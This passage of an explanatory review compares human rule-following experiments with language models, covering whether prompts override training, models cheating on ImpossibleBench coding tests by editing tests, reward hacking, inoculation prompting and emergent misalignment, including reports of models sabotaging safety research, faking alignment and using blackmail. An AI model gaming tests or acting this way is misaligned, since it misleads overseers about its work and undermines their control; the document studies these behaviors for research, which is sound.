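| 12 seconds | 30.0 | 24.0 | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 43.3 | 26.7 | 63% |

When the growth is 5 seconds, nobody could be expected to notice the difference. The error becomes obvious only when the growth exceeds 15 seconds, because the fifth wait is then longer than the 60 seconds the fixed option would take. Before that, the participant sees points arrive more slowly, but she cannot tell whether a different pattern would do better unless she tries one.

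Fujii and Okouchi group Hackenberg and Joker's results with Galizio's. The participants kept following the instructions while that did no harm, and adjusted to the schedule when following them had bad consequences. In both experiments, as in the standard one, people received accurate instructions before inaccurate ones, so a successful instruction doesn't necessarily make people unable to adjust later.

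### Rules that worked before they failed

Fox and Kyonka's 2017 experiments suggest otherwise. All participants who began with an accurate rule followed it, and nearly all of them failed to adjust when the contingencies changed. Only about half of those who began with an inaccurate rule behaved in line with it.

Surprisingly, Fox and Kyonka found that everyone who began with an inaccurate rule was mostly insensitive to the later changes in reinforcement, including the half whose behavior didn't match the rule. Following the experimenter's rule can hardly explain that half's insensitivity. They may have been following rules of their own, or the changes may have been hard for anyone to notice. Either cause could also explain some of the insensitivity of the people given accurate rules.

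The conflict with Galizio may also be smaller than it looks. His participants lost money they already had, which is hard to overlook, but people who only miss out on something better may not notice. Fox and Kyonka mention this second kind of situation when they discuss how to maintain rule-following even though "deviant behavior would be more reinforcing to the individual".

#### Losing points after a reversal

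In some experiments, people keep following a rule even though every choice that obeys it is visibly wrong. *The Impact of High Versus Low Levels of Derivation* describes a 2017 example by Harte, Barnes-Holmes and colleagues. Participants chose which of three shapes went with a sample. The rule was to pick the one least like the sample, and doing so earned points until the contingencies reversed without warning. Participants then lost points for following the rule on each of the remaining 50 choices.

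Some participants received the rule in plain words. Others first learned that an unfamiliar word, "beda", meant "least like", and then received the rule with "beda" in it. Harte and colleagues call this a derived rule, because the participant has to work out what it requires. When the reversal came after 10 choices, the two groups persisted about equally. When it came after 100, the people with the plain rule persisted significantly more. Harte, Barnes-Holmes and colleagues report in *Exploring the Impact of Coherence (Through the Presence versus Absence of Feedback)* that people with the derived rule still persisted more than people with no rule.

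The finding concerns the difference between the two types of rule, and the two lengths of practice were tested in separate experiments. The results therefore don't show that 100 successful choices entrenched the plain rule, or that people in general persisted longer after 100 choices than after 10.

Later experiments in the series varied how well people knew the unfamiliar word. Participants who had 120 opportunities to work out its meaning generally persisted more than those who had 8. In another study, people who had received feedback confirming the meaning persisted more than those who had not. This may be because uncertainty gives people a second explanation for losing points. Someone who isn't sure what "beda" means may suspect that she misunderstood the rule and try the opposite, while someone who read "least like" has to conclude that the experimenter's rule is wrong.

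Persistence can also spread beyond the situation in which the rule applied. In *Derived Insensitivity*, participants who had received rules also showed insensitivity with other stimuli that they had learned to treat as equivalent to the original ones. Such a person might have to discover more than once that a rule has failed.

These results challenge the view that people drop rules when following them leads to losses, because losing a point is as noticeable as losing 5 cents. But it may not be as unpleasant. In the experiment with 120 and 8 opportunities, everyone received €10 for taking part, regardless of their points. The order group in Kissi and colleagues' experiment also persisted while losing points that were worth nothing. Galizio's participants and Fujii and Okouchi's students had money at stake.

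### A delay or a loss?

The studies differ in how long the rule was wrong and how much people lost by following it. The last row shows do Carmo and colleagues' experiment with the false instruction to click rapidly.

| Study | When and how long the rule was wrong | Had the rule worked before? | Cost of following it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galizio, with losses | After a period of accurate instructions | Earlier instructions had | Money | People stopped following it |
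| Galizio, without losses | After a period of accurate instructions | Earlier instructions had | Effort | People kept following it |
| DeGrandpre and Buskist | Some of the time, in three successive conditions | Depended on the group | Missed points | People followed it more when it was more accurate |
| Hackenberg and Joker | Increasingly, as the schedule changed | Yes | Slower earnings | People followed it at first, then adapted |
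| Fujii and Okouchi, ratio schedule | At least six sessions of about 8 minutes | No, but students had practiced the schedules | About 9 cents a minute | All 4 dropped it, mostly after one session |
| Fujii and Okouchi, interval schedule | At least six sessions of about 8 minutes | No | Effort | 3 of 4 kept following the experimenter |
| Fox and Kyonka, accurate rule | After the contingencies changed | Yes | Whatever a change would have gained | Nearly all failed to adjust |
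| Harte and colleagues, 2017 | The last 50 choices | Yes, for 10 or 100 choices | Points | Some persisted, most of all with a plain rule after 100 choices |
| do Carmo and colleagues | Every 10-minute session | No | At least 25 cents a minute | 4 of 12 never dropped it |

Participants most often abandoned inaccurate rules when they could see what they lost by following them, the points were worth money and the experiment lasted a while. These conditions often occurred together, so the table cannot show how much each one contributed. Time alone is not enough, because Kaufman, Baron and Kopp's participants kept pressing for hours in extinction.

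Time matters when following a rule works against people. In do Carmo and colleagues' experiment, only one of the twelve students pressed slowly from the start. Seven more adjusted after the first ten-minute session, so if the experiment had ended there, nearly all the students would have seemed insensitive to reinforcement. Harte and colleagues' participants had 50 choices in which to abandon the rule, or about four minutes at five seconds a choice.

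Michael and Bernstein also reported in 1991 that the way people had learned a task had only temporary effects. If that is generally true, the measured size of rule-induced insensitivity depends on when the experimenter stops measuring. Suppose that in every ten minutes after a change, among people still responding in the old way, 20% of the instructed and 50% of the uninstructed discover the new one.

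| Time since the change | Instructed people still responding in the old way | Uninstructed people still responding in the old way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 51% | 13% |
| 1 hour | 26% | 2% |
| 2 hours | 7% | 0% |

In this example, nobody is permanently insensitive, but the gap between the groups is 30 percentage points after ten minutes, about 39 after half an hour and 7 after two hours. An experimenter who stopped after half an hour would find a large effect and might describe it as a loss of sensitivity.

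If instruction permanently prevents some people from adjusting, the figures in the middle column will stop falling. Suppose 30% of instructed people can never adjust and the rest adjust at the same rate as before. After half an hour, 66% would still be responding in the old way, and after two hours 35%. Two hours of measurement would easily distinguish this from a pure delay. Ten minutes would not, because 86% would still be responding in the old way with a permanent loss and 80% with a pure delay.

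Researchers could learn more from experiments of any length by reporting when each person changed, which Carmo and colleagues' results make possible. For the four students who never changed, they should record the time as "at least as long as the experiment". Medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a trial the same way, because assuming they will never die or leaving them out would distort the result.

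Even very long experiments might not show whether people eventually abandon an inaccurate rule if they never see that following the rule loses them points. If an instructed student in Shimoff and Matthews's low-rate experiment pressed too early only once in 500 presses, she would have only a 53% chance of earning a point for an early press even after 100 minutes, and one such point might not change her mind. Her persistence would be temporary in principle, because nothing about the instruction stops her from learning, but it could easily outlast the experiment.

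## Can a prompt override what a language model was trained to do?

A prompt can sometimes override training, depending on the model, the instruction and the task. In one set of experiments, a stricter prompt cut a model's rate of cheating on short programming problems from 92% to 1%, but on larger software projects only from 66% to 54%. Of the four explanations, a history of reinforced rule-following best predicts this variation, since it implies that prompts work to the extent that training rewarded obeying prompts of that kind. The support is indirect, because none of the experiments measured what the models' training had rewarded.

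### From schedules to models

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context. The context is the text the model is processing, including instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools it has used. A system prompt is a part of the context, usually written by a developer, that comes before the user's first message.

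A model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably follow instructions. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) explains that developers therefore train it further on many pairs of an instruction and a suitable response, often with human feedback on its answers. This step is called instruction tuning. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if it scores well, for example by passing software tests. Kumar's position paper treats instruction tuning as the machine counterpart of a human bias toward following instructions. So a prompt's influence on a model also comes from training.

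Once training has ended, no reward changes the weights. A student who loses points for pressing fast may press more slowly in the next session, but a finished model that fails a task starts the next conversation with the same weights. That leaves two contests that resemble the schedule experiments:

- **A prompt against a trained habit.** The reward that built the habit is in the past. For example, training has rewarded code that passes its tests, and a prompt now forbids forcing a faulty test to pass.
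- **A prompt against feedback in the context.** Points or error messages arrive during the conversation and contradict what the prompt implies. The model can respond to them, but what it learns is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone copies it into the next one.

When a prompt conflicts with a language model's training, the habit comes before the instruction, which reverses the order of the standard experiment. The closest human case is a study by Fujii and Okouchi, in which students practiced the schedules and then mostly ignored a false instruction to press slowly. But the students were still earning points for pressing fast, whereas a model is no longer rewarded for keeping to its habit once training ends.

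### What each explanation predicts

A simple formula, similar to the one for biased choice in the false-hint experiments, makes the first contest easier to picture. Let *o* be the strength of a model's tendency to obey a particular kind of prompt, and *h* the strength of the habit that the prompt opposes. The probability that the model obeys is

P(obey) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*o* − *h*)))

If *o* and *h* are equal, the model obeys half the time. It obeys 88% of the time if *o* is greater by 2, and 12% of the time if *h* is greater by 2. The explanations disagree about what determines *o*.

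| Explanation | Prompt against a trained habit | Prompt against feedback in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction removes behavior from the control of its consequences | The prompt prevails, whatever the habit | The prompt prevails, however clear the feedback |
| The change is never met or is hard to notice | No prediction, since there is no feedback to notice | The prompt prevails until the feedback plainly contradicts it |
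| Following rules has been rewarded in the past | The prompt prevails if training rewarded obeying that kind of prompt strongly enough to outweigh the habit | The prompt prevails if the trained tendency to obey it outweighs the trained tendency to use feedback |
| Participants do what they think the experimenter wants | The result depends on who wrote the prompt and on whether the model treats the task as a test | The same |

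If instruction displaced other control, *o* would be large for every instruction a model can understand and carry out. Under the history explanation, two trained tendencies compete, and *o* varies with the kind of prompt.

The last two explanations are harder to separate in models than in people. A student may expect the experimenter to be disappointed in her, but a finished model's weights stay the same whether or not it pleases anyone. If a model obeys developers more than users, that is probably because training rewarded it for doing so. Social demand is then a special case of reinforced rule-following, in which the model has learned to respond to prompts differently depending on who wrote them.

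### Deliberately wrong answers and uncommented code

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) looked for conventions in the example answers that developers commonly use for training, such as explaining code with comments and giving advice as a list. They built 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, most of which require a model to break such a convention. One question calls for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without a list or separate paragraphs. Another gives ten easy questions and allows the model to get only five right. Other language models graded the answers, and their grades matched those of human experts 98% of the time.

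The table shows some of the English scores, out of 100.

| Model | All eight types | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers | Unconventional formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 | 83 | 79 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 67 | 80 | 90 | 47 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54 | 80 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 83 | 31 | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 40 | 85 | 22 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 72 | 0 | 30 |

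Qwen3 without thinking has the best score in the table for writing code without comments and nearly the worst for giving wrong answers on request. If prompts displaced trained behavior broadly, a model that could do the first should also be able to do the second. The history explanation predicts this kind of unevenness. Training probably included requests for code without comments, since users often want it, but people rarely ask for wrong answers.

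The "probably" is needed because Zhang and colleagues did not have the training data of the models they tested. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Leaving out comments is easy, but getting exactly five of ten questions wrong requires keeping count, so a model could fail at that even if no trained habit interfered. In another category, no instruction goes against training. One question asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days at 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, which is missing from the options, 1,516 to 1,519. A low score in this category only means that the model did not point out the mistake.

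"Thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer, usually did better than versions of the same model that answer immediately. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reflection on what the model learned in training. Another possibility is that the reasoning repeats the unusual instruction just before the answer, where it may have more influence.

### Coding tests that honest code must fail

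A better test of whether a prompt can override a habit would keep the task the same and change only the prompt. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench*, using programming problems whose tests contradict the written specification. If the specification says a function should return 2 and a test requires 3, correct code fails. A model can pass only by violating the specification, so the researchers count every pass as cheating.

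They altered 103 short problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. For the short problems, they compared four prompts. The loosest told the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests. The next left out the words about passing the tests. The strictest told the model not to shape its code to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if it found a flawed one. All four forbade changing the tests. On SWE-bench, they compared adapted versions of the strictest prompt and a looser one.

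| Model and task | Cheating with a looser prompt | Cheating with the strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, software projects | 55% | 50% |

GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time even when the prompt mentioned only the specification, so they did not need to be told to pass the tests in order to cheat. Under the loosest prompt, cheating could have been obedience, since that prompt told the model to pass every test.

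GPT-5's odds of cheating fell from about 11.5:1 to about 1:99 on the short problems, a change of about 7 in *o* − *h*. On the software projects, the change was about 0.5. The 7 is rough, because 1% of 103 problems is a single problem, but the difference is far too large to come from rounding. The same model understood nearly the same instruction in both cases, which is evidence against the claim that a prompt displaces trained behavior broadly.

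Zhong and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference that fits the history explanation. On SWE-bench, the models worked with tools for running code and editing files. Models also cheated more when they had more elaborate tools, and the researchers suspect that developers do most of their later training in settings like these. If so, the habit of getting tests to pass would be strongest there. Longer tasks may also weaken a prompt by putting many thousands of words between the instruction and the decision to cheat.

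#### Stopping was not always possible

The strictest prompt told models to stop, but the experiment required them to complete a fixed number of turns and sent back a report of the failed tests after each failed submission. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the attempt by requesting human help, GPT-5's cheating on the software projects fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. So some of the cheating that looked like habit overriding the prompt happened because models had no practical way to obey it. Students who knew that pressing fast no longer earned points, but didn't know what to do instead, were in a similar position.

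The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The models also differed in how they cheated. More than 79% of the cheating by Claude models consisted of changing the tests, which the prompt forbade in capital letters. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which left the tests alone. In one case, GPT-5 wrote a value that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests could both pass. The prompt's wording was the same for all the models, so it can't easily explain these differences. Differences in training are the obvious candidate.

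Failure reports had a small effect on cheating. Averaged over the models, the cheating rate on the software projects was 33% with a single submission and 38% when models could try again after a report. But the models could read the tests from the start, so even without a report they could see what passing required.

### Does it matter who gives the instruction?

Developers intend a system prompt to take precedence over a user's message. If a model gives the system prompt more authority, as a student might give the experimenter, it should follow the system prompt when the two conflict. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models from 2024. The researchers combined 100 tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one constraint in the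 system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, for a total of 1,200 conflicts.

The models followed a constraint 75–91% of the time when it was given alone. When constraints conflicted, the models followed the one in the system prompt, on average, from 10% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 46% (GPT-4o mini) of the time.

Because each pair appeared both ways round, a model that always wrote in lowercase would obey the system prompt half the time. The models did have such preferences. All six favored lowercase over capitals, for instance, which is what most of their training text looks like. A score of 46% is therefore close to what we'd expect if the source of the instruction made no difference. Qwen's 10% means that it usually followed the user or satisfied neither constraint. It may give users more authority, but the user's message also comes last, so its position would explain the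 result equally well.

Making the priority clear helped more than putting the instruction in the right place. The table shows how often three of the models followed the constraint that was supposed to take priority.

| Model | System prompt against user message | Told which constraint wins, in the system prompt | The same, with the constraints labeled | The same, with the rule in the user's message |
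|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 44% | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 17% | 39% | 54% |

The last two columns are evidence against a simple version of the social explanation, because a statement of priority worked at least as well when it came from the user as when it came from the developer.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did show one sign of ranking instructions by their source. GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in 12% of its answers, and in those answers it followed the user's constraint less than 1% of the time. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI having trained these models to rank instructions this way. If they are right, the source of a prompt matters to the extent that training made it matter, as the history explanation predicts.

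Their attempt to teach the same skill to a small Llama model is less encouraging. They trained it on four types of conflict and tested it on the other two, and the gains were inconsistent. If rule-following is a single learned class of behavior, as Skinner thought, rewarding obedience in some cases should increase it in others. The result is weak evidence against his view because the training was brief and the model small, but it suggests that training a model to follow system prompt instructions about language may not make it follow those about length.

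### When feedback contradicts the prompt

In the second contest, the model can see evidence that the prompt is misleading. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had models choose repeatedly among three options that gave an average of 75, 50 and 25 points. In one condition, the options had random names such as "f4tjo5". In another, the option that gave 25 was named "Highest" and the one that gave 75 was named "Lowest". The options appeared as slot machines, fields to farm or clothes to recommend.

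The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if a model always picks the best option and 1 if it always picks the worst. A simple algorithm that ignores names scored 0.15.

| Model | Regret with random names | Regret with "Highest" on the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.17 to 0.27 |

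In these runs, each option always gave the same number of points, so trying each one once would have shown which was best. OLMo's regret of 1.00 when recommending clothes means that it chose the worst option essentially every time. It got feedback on every turn, but 25 points looks like a fair reward to anyone who hasn't seen the option that gives 75. The same problem arose in Shimoff and Matthews's low-rate experiment, where the instructed pace kept earning points.

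Austin and colleagues then made all the payoffs negative, so that the options took away 25, 50 and 75 points. The differences between the options stayed the same, but the models explored substantially more. In a further experiment, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its payoff between −2 and 2. OLMo and Qwen were much more likely to switch to another option when the payoff was below zero, but the size of the payoff had no clear effect.

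This is good evidence for the discriminability explanation. A loss, unlike a small gain, looks like a sign that something is wrong, and losses had a similar effect on Galizio's participants. But zero is special only because of the models' training, in which, Austin and colleagues argue, negative numbers usually accompany bad outcomes. So a model's training also affects which feedback is plain to it.

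These results call for caution because a name like "Highest" implies which option is best but doesn't tell the model to choose it, so a direct instruction might be harder or easier to abandon. Each condition also had only ten runs, which the researchers acknowledge is too few for firm statistical claims.

Warning the models that the names might be misleading made them explore slightly more. Adding "Make sure to explore" had a much larger effect. Shimoff and Matthews's students similarly adjusted when their task was to work out how to earn the most. But when the names were accurate, both additions usually made the results worse.

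#### Changes in the middle of a task

The names in those experiments were wrong from the start. To test whether models adjust to a change, researchers have borrowed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, a person matches cards by color, shape or number, is told "correct" or "incorrect" to learn which rule applies, and has to notice when the rule changes.

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how well models do when a rule changes. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that all the models it tested were much less accurate than people. More feedback on the new rule did not reduce the mistakes the models made by keeping the old one, although the instructions had told them that the rule would change. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models except DeepSeek finished the first set of matches in fewer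 rounds than people did. But the first set comes before any change, so that result shows how fast models find a rule, not how readily they give one up.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested how newer models respond to change in a more practical task. The models arranged meetings over 90 turns using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure message. The working group could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65. No instruction recommended any group, so any persistence with one group came from the model's own experience in the conversation.

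Ye's score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each possible change. A model that sends half its calls there after each of two changes scores 0.25. Ye also tried prompting the model to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Score with the standard prompt | Score with the added prompt | Turns with no working tool, after a change to a new group |
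|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18%, then 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36%, then 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61%, then 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34%, then 44% |

GPT-5.5's low first score is misleading because the model often called several groups of tools at once and so usually completed the task. Gemini and MiMo had a more serious problem. When the working group changed to one that had not worked before, they often called no working tool at all. Poor discriminability can't easily explain this, because every failed call was reported as a failure and the models still did not try the remaining group.

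The same added sentence changed one model's habits almost completely and left another's alone. Because the sentence agreed with the feedback, this didn't test a conflict between the two. Ye links the difference between models to general capability, since the two models that responded also scored higher on a broad index of ability. But with only four models, the effect of capability can't be separated from the effect of how each company trained its own.

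### Does the model treat the task as a test?

The social explanation also predicts that a prompt will have a different effect if the model treats the task as a test. Ye searched the models' written reasoning for explicit references to a benchmark, test or experiment. They appeared in none of DeepSeek's 35,095 passages and in 37 of MiMo's 44,240, and those 37 came from 8 of 273 runs. Openly recognizing a test therefore can't explain much of how these two models behaved.

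The search can't rule out an influence that never appears in the reasoning, and Ye did not compare behavior in runs with and without such remarks. The other experiments did not vary whether the task looked like a test either. The contradictory tests in Zhong and colleagues' coding problems are obviously odd, and a model that notices this might cheat more if training had rewarded high test scores, or less if training had rewarded good behavior under inspection. Demand characteristics can likewise shift people's behavior in either direction.

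Researchers could find out whether a model obeys a given prompt because it appears to be taking a test by presenting the same task twice, once with signs that it is an evaluation and once with signs that a real customer is waiting. If the model obeyed equally often in both versions, the test-taking part of the social explanation would be wrong for that prompt.

### Disobedience, inability and an unseen history

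The results count most clearly against the idea that prompts broadly displace trained behavior. Discriminability helps explain the results with misleading names, but it doesn't predict whether a prompt will override a habit, and it doesn't explain why some models kept calling broken tools. The history explanation covers more of the evidence, though partly because it is so flexible. If a model follows a prompt, we can say that training rewarded following that kind of prompt, and if it doesn't, that training rewarded something else more. Without the training record, this is as circular as attributing a student's persistence to a childhood nobody observed.

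It is also hard to tell a model that can follow an instruction but doesn't from one that can't. Geng and colleagues handled this best by first testing each constraint alone. Zhang and colleagues had no such check, so a low score for deliberately wrong answers may mean that a model's habit was too strong or that it lost count. More capable models can carry out stranger instructions, so prompts would seem more powerful in newer models even if their training rewarded obedience no more than before.

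More capable models do not always follow prompts better. In Ye's experiment, the stronger models responded better to the added prompt. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Companies have since released models more capable than GPT-5.5, the strongest in any of these experiments, so the percentages may already be out of date for the best systems.

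Developers choose a model's training history, so researchers can observe it, unlike a student's upbringing. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment in which a model first learns rules of conduct from human feedback while pursuing assigned goals, and then receives rewards only for completing tasks. Varying the length of each phase would show how much prior experience the conduct needs to last, and reversing the order would show how much human feedback it takes to undo habits learned from task rewards.

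That design tests how long trained behavior survives further training. To test whether prompts can override training, researchers could train two copies of a model to pass coding tests and reward only one of them for stopping when told that a test is faulty. They would then give both copies the same instruction to stop, on new problems. If prompts generally override trained behavior, the copies should obey equally often. If obedience depends on what training rewarded, the copy rewarded for stopping should obey more often, especially on problems that resemble its training. Giving half the instructions as a developer and half as a user would show whether the source matters beyond what training taught.

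## What happens when a prompt contradicts the reward during training?

If training rewards a response that the prompt forbids, a model should gradually learn to give that response, as long as it sometimes tries it. This setup is closer to the standard experiment than prompting a finished model is, because the rewards are still changing the learner. The evidence only partly supports the prediction. The prompt used in training also affects how the model behaves later without it.

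### How a reward changes the response to a prompt

Suppose a model has to fix a program whose test is faulty, and the prompt says not to edit the test. If the model obeys, the test fails and it earns 0. If it edits the test, it earns 1. Let *p* be the probability that it edits the test when it reads this prompt, written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

where *z* is a number that depends on the weights. Each attempt has three steps:

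1. The model responds, editing the test with probability *p*.
2. The grader gives a reward, *r*.
3. An update changes the weights to make that response more likely in the same context, in proportion to the reward. After an edit, *z* rises by η · *r* · (1 − *p*), where η is the learning rate. After an obedient response, *z* falls by η · *r* · *p*.

This is a simple version of REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from rewards. Obeying gets a reward of 0, so it leaves *z* unchanged. Suppose η is 1 and the model initially edits the test 5% of the time.

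| Rewarded edits so far | Probability of editing | Average attempts until the next edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 | 12% | 8 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 |
| 3 | 41% | 2 |
| 4 | 56% | 2 |

After about 35 attempts, on average, the model is more likely to edit the test than to obey. The prohibition is still in the prompt, but it affects the process only through the starting value of *p*. The update doesn't protect an instruction from the reward, so the claim that instruction removes behavior from the control of its consequences doesn't hold in this example.

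However, the number of attempts needed depends heavily on how often the model edits the test at the start. A model that edits it once in 100 attempts needs about 165 attempts to reach the same point, and one that edits it once in 10,000 needs about 16,000. A model that never edits the test never changes. Developers often score each response relative to others in the same batch, which makes obeying less likely when another response earns more. But if every response in the batch obeys, they all earn the same reward and the model still isn't updated.

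So the process resembles people abandoning an inaccurate rule that costs them money, as Galizio's participants did, and it also requires contact with the consequences. But a student whose points stop may decide to try something else, whereas the model in the example reaches the alternative only by chance. Irregular rewards are also less of an obstacle for the model. If editing is rewarded one time in three, learning takes about three times as many attempts. Many of Newman's students, whose disobedience was rewarded that rarely, gave it up after a few tries or never tried it.

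### Models that don't find the loophole

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how models learn it, using a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, the numbers 3, 5 and 7 can reach a target of 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. The reward depends only on passing the check, so a model can also earn it by rewriting the check or changing the target. The researchers separately recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

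Only two of the eight models the researchers trained with this reward learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, which also earned reward. The researchers then took models that had not hacked and, before the reward training, trained them on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted. The models still almost never hacked at the start of the reward training, but several learned to within 100 steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up hacking over 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

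The example above explains how so few demonstrations can matter. A rise from one hack in 10,000 attempts to one in 100 would be hard to notice, but it would cut the time needed to learn the hack by a factor of nearly 100. Similarly, people were more likely to find an efficient pressing speed if they had already practiced at a similar speed.

None of these runs included an instruction not to modify the tests. Khalifa and colleagues added one and repeated the reward training with the model that had hacked most, Qwen2.5-7B trained on the contaminated examples. They compared this with changing the reward and with removing the hacks from the examples.

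| Change | Hacking | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Milder prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Stricter prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Smaller reward for hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Hacks removed from the examples | Near zero | About 78% |

Hacking was rewarded in the first two rows but did not become dominant, which the update example doesn't predict. Perhaps the prohibition made hacks so rare that the reward seldom reinforced them. But a model that solves no puzzles isn't simply following its instructions, and something else may have gone wrong in its training. The experiment also tested only one model. It is therefore weak evidence that a prohibition can withstand a contrary reward, and better evidence that changing the reward works more reliably than prohibiting the behavior it favors.

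### Asking for the unwanted behavior

A developer who cannot fix a faulty reward can instead change the prompt to agree with it. Inoculation prompting means asking for the unwanted behavior during training and then using the model without that request. This may work because the update after a rewarded edit is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model edits the test. That factor is 0.95 if the model edits the test 5% of the time, but only 0.05 if it already does so 95% of the time, as it might when the prompt asks for it.

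The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so some of the change carries over to prompts that don't mention tests. Suppose half of the change carries over, and that the model edits the test 5% of the time when it has no instruction either way.

| Prompt during training | Editing under that prompt | Change in *z* | Editing later, with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids editing | Rises from 5% to 95% | 5.9 | 50% |
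| Asks for editing | Rises from 95% to 99% | 1.7 | 11% |

The share of one half is an assumption, and a different share would change the figures. Whatever the share, the model that was asked to edit learns less that it can carry over, because it had less left to learn.

This is the same logic as blocking, in which an instruction leaves a student little to learn from her points. That lack of learning is a problem in the student's case, but it is intended here.

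Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on responses they supply. Each supplied response works like a rewarded one, but the model is certain to encounter it because it doesn't have to try it first. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Trained normally, the model picked up both habits and used them on unrelated questions. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

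Training a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it behave badly in general, for example by expressing hostility to humans. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehavior is known as emergent misalignment. In one experiment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompt greatly reduced it, although the models still learned to write insecure code. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention flawed code made no difference.

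In a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one about Python style, did much worse. In four other comparisons, prompts that elicited the unwanted behavior more strongly before training generally prevented more of it afterward, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

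The formula predicts this, but the Qwen2 results are an exception. None of the prompts made the untrained model hack, so they did not raise *p*, yet they still worked. The model may have learned during training to hack only when it saw the prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports an argument by Riché and Warncke that part of the benefit comes from training under any fixed prompt, whatever its content. Unrelated prompts worked poorly, so this cannot explain the whole benefit.

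Inoculation also leaves the behavior available. Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could bring it back fairly easily, including a short coding prompt that had not appeared in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that brought it back most strongly put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. This is a correlation in one family of models, but it fits the idea that the model has learned when to behave badly rather than not to.

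### Reward hacking in production training

Neither of the 2025 papers on inoculation tested reward-driven training. An Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues did so in November 2025, studying reward hacking in the kind of training Anthropic uses for its own models. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, pretend to share their developers' aims, and reason about harmful goals. When a system prompt presented hacking as acceptable during training, the models still hacked but did not develop the wider misbehavior. This was the most reliable of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

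Jose and Stastny replicated the finding with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used the 103 short programming problems with incorrect tests from ImpossibleBench and a system prompt that hinted at ways to hack. In some runs, they added "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the prompt. They tested whether the models would, for example, use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that learned to hack without the added statement scored 0.25 to 0.36 for misalignment, on a scale where higher is worse. Those trained with the statement scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

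The model here still learned what the reward favored, but the prompt changed what else it learned. One interpretation is that hacking without permission, unlike hacking with permission, teaches the model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

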